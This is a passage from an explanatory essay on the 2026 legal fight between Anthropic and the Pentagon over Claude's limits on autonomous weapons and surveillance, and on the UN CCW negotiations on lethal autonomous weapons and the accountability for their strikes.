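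The government denied that it wanted the weapons Anthropic feared. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But "involvement" is a loose word, since an officer who launches a munition is involved even if the munition then chooses its own target. The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a company decide. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

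Hegseth's formal decision followed on 3 March. It relied on two laws that let the department exclude risky suppliers from its systems, one specific to the military and the other a broader 2018 act. In a supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained that the company had wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that its leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for any exception to their limits.

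If Michael's account is right, the arrangement would have been awkward for Anthropic too, because a company that approved an exception for a particular attack would share responsibility for the deaths. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied ever wanting a part in operational decisions and said the two limits concerned broad areas of use.

### Two courts, two laws

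Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and won in one. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the military law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic could access Claude once the military had installed it, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The morning after Hegseth's decision, Michael had even written to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

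The ruling did not give Anthropic a right to keep its limits in military contracts. The judge wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The department could have declined to renew the contract and bought another model.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law does not require a bad motive. They answered the argument that Anthropic could not alter an installed model by pointing out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each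 time it trains a new version, and that the military could not keep using old versions for ever. On free speech, they found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority dwelt on how unpredictable such models are. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had used much the same fact to argue for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If nobody can be sure how a model will behave, that is a reason to be wary both of its supplier and of letting the model choose whom to kill. The concern about letting a model choose whom to kill applies equally to any company that replaces Anthropic.

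Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as deliberate subversion, which would not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

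On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

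### Whether a refusal can stop a weapon

A supplier can stop a weapon only if the weapon needs something that no one else will sell. Claude does not seem to meet that condition. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and many autonomous weapons do not need a language model. The Harpy could find and attack radars decades before Claude existed, and a drone can recognise trucks with a much smaller neural network.

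The Pentagon would need only one willing supplier, even if most companies objected. If five companies could supply the software and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33 per cent. With ten companies, it would be about 11 per cent.

Real companies watch each other, so their choices are not independent. An agreement among all of them to refuse could work where a single refusal fails, and Anthropic had some support elsewhere in the industry. Several trade associations filed briefs on its side, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. CCIA, one of the associations, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had increased uncertainty for contractors. But a company can want protection from the Pentagon and still be willing to sell to it.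 If the appeals ruling stands, the next supplier to refuse will know it could lose far more than one contract.

Refusing can still cause delay. Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace Claude, and the department tests every new model before using it. Anthropic did not try to exploit this delay. It offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the change so that troops would not lose their tools during a war. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep its own model out of autonomous weapons for now. A company that wanted to stop such weapons altogether might have acted differently.

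Even if the Pentagon had accepted the two limits, they would have been hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak, which is how the public learned of the warnings that preceded the Minab strike. A contractual limit would have given the company grounds to complain or withdraw, but would not have given a bereaved family anyone to prosecute.

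The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case, used accountability as an argument against Anthropic. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials "accountable to the President and the American people", according to *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It has a point, because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive who limits what their army may do. But voters can hold officials accountable only if they are told what happened, and the Pentagon withheld its report on the Minab school until after an election. Being accountable to voters is also different from being liable to punishment for a particular death.

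A supplier's refusal may do more for accountability afterwards than to prevent a weapon. During the negotiations, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic did not believe Claude was safe to use in lethal autonomous warfare. If officials had put Claude into an autonomous weapon anyway and its mistakes had killed civilians, a prosecutor could have used that warning as evidence of recklessness. The warning would be weaker evidence if the weapon used another company's model, although Amodei's public statement covered all of the most advanced systems.

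But a company can give such a warning without refusing. A cautious supplier could describe every known fault, sell the software to the government's specifications and keep its immunity as a contractor. The officials who bought the software would then have to answer for the results.

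## UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to November 2026

Anthropic could keep only its own software out of a weapon, but governments could agree that nobody will build it, which they have discussed at the United Nations since 2013. In April of that year Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to stop developing and testing what he called lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on rules. He argued, in a version of Sparrow's argument, that if a weapon's nature made it impossible to hold anyone responsible for its effects, using it should count as unethical and unlawful. But he also suggested that states might permit such weapons if somebody accepted responsibility in advance and officials reviewed the recordings after each lethal use.

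The talks soon moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed later in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and afterwards set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

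In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. One was that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another restated that states must check during development whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Many governments hoped that a review conference in December 2021 would open negotiations on a treaty, but it only extended the group's discussions, which took ten days in 2022, according to GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker.

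### The last nine months of drafting

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) from 2024 to 2026 and kept revising a single draft. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained wording the group had provisionally agreed on, though no part was final until the group agreed on the whole text. The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026.

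States reopened much of the draft in between. Automatic transcripts published by the United Nations (2026) show delegates disputing most of the important paragraphs a day before the deadline. On 3 September, the substantive paragraphs ended at number 47. By the next evening, the recommendations were in paragraph 46, so at least two substantive paragraphs had been removed or merged.

Austria complained about this a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria regretted that "important paragraphs" had gone and that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but still thought the agreement on core elements was "no minor feat". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that the report did not fully reflect three years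 of progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft covered a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. The chair still used "functionally integrated" in the 2026 wording quoted in a working paper by Sari (2026), an international lawyer. The final report uses the looser phrase "operating together", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Between them, the components must be able to find, choose and attack a target without an operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life".

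Functional integration meant that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch told delegates that "operating together" meant much the same. A post on EJIL: Talk! questions this, because in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. Read literally, the new phrase could cover all of these, so states might have to review the lawfulness of software that is not itself a weapon.

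That would help an investigator, since the program that picked the target would clearly be part of the weapon. But the definition does not cover the software used in Gaza or Iran, as long as people approve each target. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target still intervenes, in the ordinary sense of the word.

Shortly before adoption, in den Bosch put several understandings on record, according to the United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its makers intended crews to fly it by hand. The American directive is more lenient here, because one of its exemptions depends on how a weapon is "intended" to function. Like the directive, the report distinguishes between a particular formation that people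 have chosen and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses.

The words about loss of life were a late addition. The December draft had stated that a weapon could still count if people used it only to injure or to destroy objects. On 3 September, a speaker from Nottingham University objected that the law of war also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage, so it made no sense to put death first. The chair answered the next day that the definition depends on capability here too. A drone that can kill counts even when it hits only an empty truck. Few armed drones would fall outside the definition on that reading, though a future negotiator could dispute it.

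### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

Under the December draft, the weapons needed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with international law, and states were supposed to secure it in several ways. A human would assess the legal obligations. Commanders would limit what types of target a weapon could attack on its own, where, for how long and how many times. A weapon could not significantly change its mission, including by learning during it, without human intervention. It would have an off switch or a way to disable itself, and armies would use it only against military objects inside a defined perimeter.

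In the final week the chair reversed the phrase, to "control and human judgement". Read strictly, only the judgement now has to be human. The reasons are in the transcript of the discussion (United Nations, 2026). Israel said the old phrase invited people to think of continuous human control over a weapon in operation. It preferred to say that humans can exercise judgement through a weapon's design and settings, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one part of a wider set of controls. Software that stops a drone from leaving a valley is one such control, although nobody operates it during the flight.

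Singapore opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It argued that air defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a human to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC accepted part of this argument, telling the group that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control of the weapon, but requires humans to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

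Other delegations accepted the change reluctantly. Panama argued that human control was necessary to determine who would be legally responsible if a weapon's attack was a war crime. Greece preferred the old order but agreed to the new one because another sentence made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that the same sentence, which allowed humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly", could let their involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

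For the munition that circles over farmland for 30 minutes, the change makes little difference to the decision to launch. The commander must still judge what it is likely to hit, and she can be asked to defend that judgement. The change matters more after launch. A school party might stop beside the rocket launcher ten minutes into the mission. Under the old phrase, a critic could have argued that someone should have been watching with the power to abort. Under the new phrase, the army can reply that the time limit and the small area were the control, and that the commander exercised her judgement before launch. That may be a fair answer when the munition flies for half an hour over empty fields, but it is a poor one if it circles over a province for a week.

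The specific measures also became weaker in the last days. On 3 September, Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in the paragraph on the factors that people should weigh. It said the words turned a legal duty into an operational preference and could excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting. Stop Killer Robots feared that governments would treat the measures as a list of options. The ICRC had already called them a minimum. It noted that they set no maximum area or time, and wanted to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. If an army borrows a civilian truck, a sensor may not detect when the truck returns to civilian use.

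After adoption, France listed limits on a system's power to change its own mission parameters among the subjects still missing. Turkey had referred to a paragraph about mission parameters only hours before adoption, so the group may have weakened that clause rather than removed it. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

### The clause on manufacture

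Only one clause in the December draft dealt directly with making the weapons. States were to "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" any LAWS that could not be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. They could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy those afterwards.

By 3 September the chair had removed the clause. Germany "deeply" regretted this, and Chile, Cuba, Ireland, New Zealand, the Philippines and Sri Lanka also expressed regret or concern, but none was willing to block the report over it. Germany asked the meeting to record that it still considered manufacture and transfer an integral part of any future negotiations, and Ireland accepted the deletion on the understanding that states could raise the subject again. The Nottingham speaker called the omission illogical, arguing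 that if the text prohibited certain uses, it should at least ask states not to make weapons that could only be used in those ways.

The clause would have stopped fewer weapons than its wording suggests, because it would have covered only those with no lawful use anywhere. By Schmitt's reasoning about Iraq's Scud missiles, an army could lawfully use even a drone that cannot tell a lorry from a tank, if it did so in an empty desert. A government that wanted such a weapon could nearly always think of a place to use it lawfully. The clause also did not mention accountability, so it would have allowed a weapon even if nobody could fairly be held responsible for its mistakes, as long as its use complied with the law.

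Even so, the loss of a rule about manufacture and transfer matters, because a parliament or an export office could also apply such a rule in peacetime. A rule about use applies once a war has begun, when the only people able to enforce it are usually the officers who want to use the weapon.

The prohibitions on use remained. The December draft prohibited using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, using them if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", and aiming them at civilians. Russia did not object to the substance of the first prohibition, paragraph 31, but wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used". Norway replied that the two versions had nearly the same effect, but that many states wanted to divide autonomous weapons into a prohibited class and a regulated one, and "prohibited" reflected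 this better. Russia seems to have won, because Turkey's statement the next evening lists paragraph 31 among those that use "must". The United States was concerned that the other two prohibitions overlapped with the rest of the text.

Another paragraph would have required states to take all these rules into account when they design and develop weapons. Russia called it redundant and asked to delete it. Brazil answered that design is the most critical phase for ensuring that a weapon can later comply, and Mexico refused to let the paragraph be weakened. But a company can take a rule into account and still build the weapon, so this paragraph would not have prevented that either.

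### Weapons reviews

The legal review is the remaining safeguard before a weapon reaches an army. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Under the December draft, every state "should" conduct such reviews. By September the verb was "must", but only in accordance with each state's own obligations, so the change gives states outside the Protocol no new duty. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, objected to language copied from it and wanted a further qualification.

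The December draft also asked states to review any later change that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks targets. This matters for weapons that depend on software. If an army approved a drone in March and in June installed an update that accepts blurrier images as trucks, the March review would no longer describe the drone. The United States said on 3 September that it "cannot accept" the paragraph. Russia called it unnecessary, and the United Kingdom thought the wording confused the lawfulness of a change with that of the weapon. Brazil called the subject "absolutely central" and sought a compromise. France and the United States later listed the review of modified systems among the questions the group had not agreed on. The Pentagon's own directive already requires new tests after software changes, which is stricter than anything the United States would accept on this point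 at the UN.

Even with a complete set of reviews, the government that wants the weapon would still make the decision. The December draft only encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Reviewers also check whether a weapon's use would be lawful, not whether a court could convict somebody if it went wrong. They could reject a weapon for lack of accountability only if states made accountability a condition of lawfulness, which states have not done.

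### What became of the accountability clauses

The December draft had five provisions on responsibility and accountability. The table compares each provision with delegations' comments on it in the United Nations transcript of 3 September.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Discussion on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | States, parties to a conflict and individuals, since responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" | Russia wanted both nouns restored; the United States wanted time to consider what "accountable" meant |
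| Individual accountability | States must ensure it, including through a responsible chain of human command | No objections |
| Clear interfaces, guidance and training | States should provide them | Russia and India preferred "are encouraged to"; Switzerland, Ireland and Sweden defended "should" |
| Violations of the law | States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress them | The United States wanted to cover only breaches of a state's own obligations, and Turkey only a state's own territory |
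| Incidents that may be violations | States must have effective internal mechanisms for "investigation, reporting and appropriate action" | The quoted words had already gone; Russia wanted "are encouraged to", the United States and Britain "need to" |

The idea that machines cannot take over responsibility very probably stayed in the text through the last night of talks. Nobody had asked to remove it, and Peru had singled it out as a major achievement. Nobody disputed the requirement of individual accountability either. After the text was adopted, France said that it set out how accountability works in principle, but listed "the practical implementation of accountability" among the missing subjects. Italy mentioned measures to safeguard human responsibility.

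The families of Minab lack the practical part of accountability. The dispute is over whether the Pentagon will publish its report and discipline anyone, since nobody in the American government denies that humans are responsible for strikes on Iran. A clear duty to investigate and report would have given other governments a specific provision to cite, though even the December version covered only "internal" mechanisms. The United States said it reserved "must" for existing legal obligations and did not believe this paragraph stated one.

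States also disagreed about whether weapons should have to leave records that investigators could use. A clause on testing called for weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable, and an earlier version had also included "explainable". Pakistan could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability, which the Nottingham speaker defined as recording and being able to reconstruct what a system did. Israel said it was unclear what standard "traceable" set, and the United States preferred to delete the clause. France's list of subjects missing from the report includes the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, which probably refers to this clause. If so, the report affirms that people are accountable but omits the requirement for records that would help identify them.

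Turkey joined the consensus on the basis of its own reading of the report, and asked the UN to publish that reading. It interprets every "must" in the report as repeating obligations a state already has, not as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Turkey said the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and do not require constant human control at every phase of use. It also said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require states to share source code or training data, and that the work should not become the basis of a legally binding instrument.

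One state's statement does not settle what a text means for other states. But no state has to accept more than Turkey did, because the report only recommends elements for a future instrument and creates no obligations. The reference to source code would also matter to a court. If a software flaw caused a strike to kill the wrong people, the code and the training data might be the best evidence of who had been careless.

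### Why states say that people remain responsible

Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The CCW states have maintained since 2019 that people remain responsible for it. Both start from nearly the same premise, that a machine cannot be held responsible. In the December draft, people remain responsible "since" responsibility cannot pass to machines, but Sparrow concludes that there may be nobody left to hold responsible. The diplomats' conclusion follows only if somebody is always responsible, which is the assumption Sparrow attacked.

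One explanation is that the states are making a rule, whereas Sparrow is asking whether such a rule would be fair. A parliament can make dog owners liable for bites without settling what the dog intended. Governments can likewise announce that they will not accept "the machine did it" as an excuse, which is useful against an officer who would otherwise try it. But this does not establish the guilty state of mind that a criminal court needs to convict, and that gap was Human Rights Watch's main legal objection.

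The draft also assigns less responsibility than it first appears to, since states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", not for everything the weapons do. This is close to Himmelreich's view that a commander answers for the risk she imposed. If the risk was reasonable and a farmer died anyway, she would meet the draft's requirement by explaining her decision. That would not resolve Sparrow's complaint that nobody can fairly be blamed for the farmer's death.

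A state can be responsible for a violation even when no individual is to blame. If a text lists states before individuals, its claim that somebody is always responsible can therefore be true even when there is nobody to prosecute.

The rule against using a weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited does more to answer Sparrow's objection. If armies obeyed it, they could not use the machines that worried him, and commanders would know enough about the remaining weapons to answer for them. People would then stay responsible because armies had given up the weapons for which no one could be. The rule's effect depends on how well someone must be able to anticipate what a weapon will do, and neither the December draft nor the September discussion set a figure. Turkey said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn.

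The statement is also popular because it requires very little of governments. A government that intends to investigate its own strikes, in secret and under its own law, can promise full human accountability without changing its plans. Campaigners support the statement because they want somebody to answer for each death. Russia, which wants no new restrictions, was the delegation that asked to strengthen the wording by including both "responsible" and "accountable".

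### Positions before the November conference

The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Support for negotiating had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties.

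The main governments described their positions at the preparatory meeting in September, in the United Nations transcript:

- The United States praised the new definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wanted several more years of work, with more sessions, expert subgroups and a voluntary exchange of national practices.
- Russia saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions or prohibitions. It held that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.
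- China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It did not call for a treaty.
- India wanted continued deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

European governments agreed on much of the aim but differed in urgency. Austria demanded a negotiating mandate and said that another round of discussion would solve nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. France preferred negotiations but offered to accept whatever could win consensus. The United Kingdom stressed broad support and did not ask for a treaty.

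Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that prepared the decision on autonomous weapons, a role that called for some impartiality, but in September Peru's delegation had fought to keep the prohibitions as drafted, preserve the clauses on legal reviews and bias, and restore the word "explainable".

Most of these governments insisted on keeping the talks in the CCW, where the major military powers take part. South Africa and South Korea warned that separate talks would divide international efforts. The General Assembly is the obvious alternative because it can decide by majority. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a text written with future negotiations in view. The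 United States, which had supported the first resolution, joined Russia in voting against it. These resolutions are not binding, and a state could vote for more talks without supporting a ban.

### A two-year mandate with no decision on legal force

By the middle of the conference, campaigners had raised their count of supporting states to 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the figure includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

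The support of 98 states was not enough to secure agreement under the consensus rule. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law governs the technology. On 21 November the parties settled for a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

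The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". That is defensible, since the group must now write the instrument itself, having previously been asked to write elements of one. The ICRC, which had warned during the conference that states must act now, regretted afterwards that they had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained that the compromise would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, though the December draft had not included such a ban either.

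The delay helps both sides. Governments that would never have agreed to negotiate a treaty can help draft one, sentence by sentence, and supporters of a treaty can try to restore what they lost in September, starting with Germany's clause on manufacture. But the same rule will apply in 2028, so a state that dislikes the finished text can refuse to make it binding, even after insisting that it be weakened.

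Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Most states agreed to give up anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, after consensus in the CCW had produced only partial limits, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could strictly ban their manufacture and transfer and require independent investigations of wrongful strikes. It would bind the countries that joined and stop companies there from selling prohibited weapons or parts for them abroad. If the United States and Russia stayed out, it would not require them to build fewer drones or to tell victims' families who had approved a strike.
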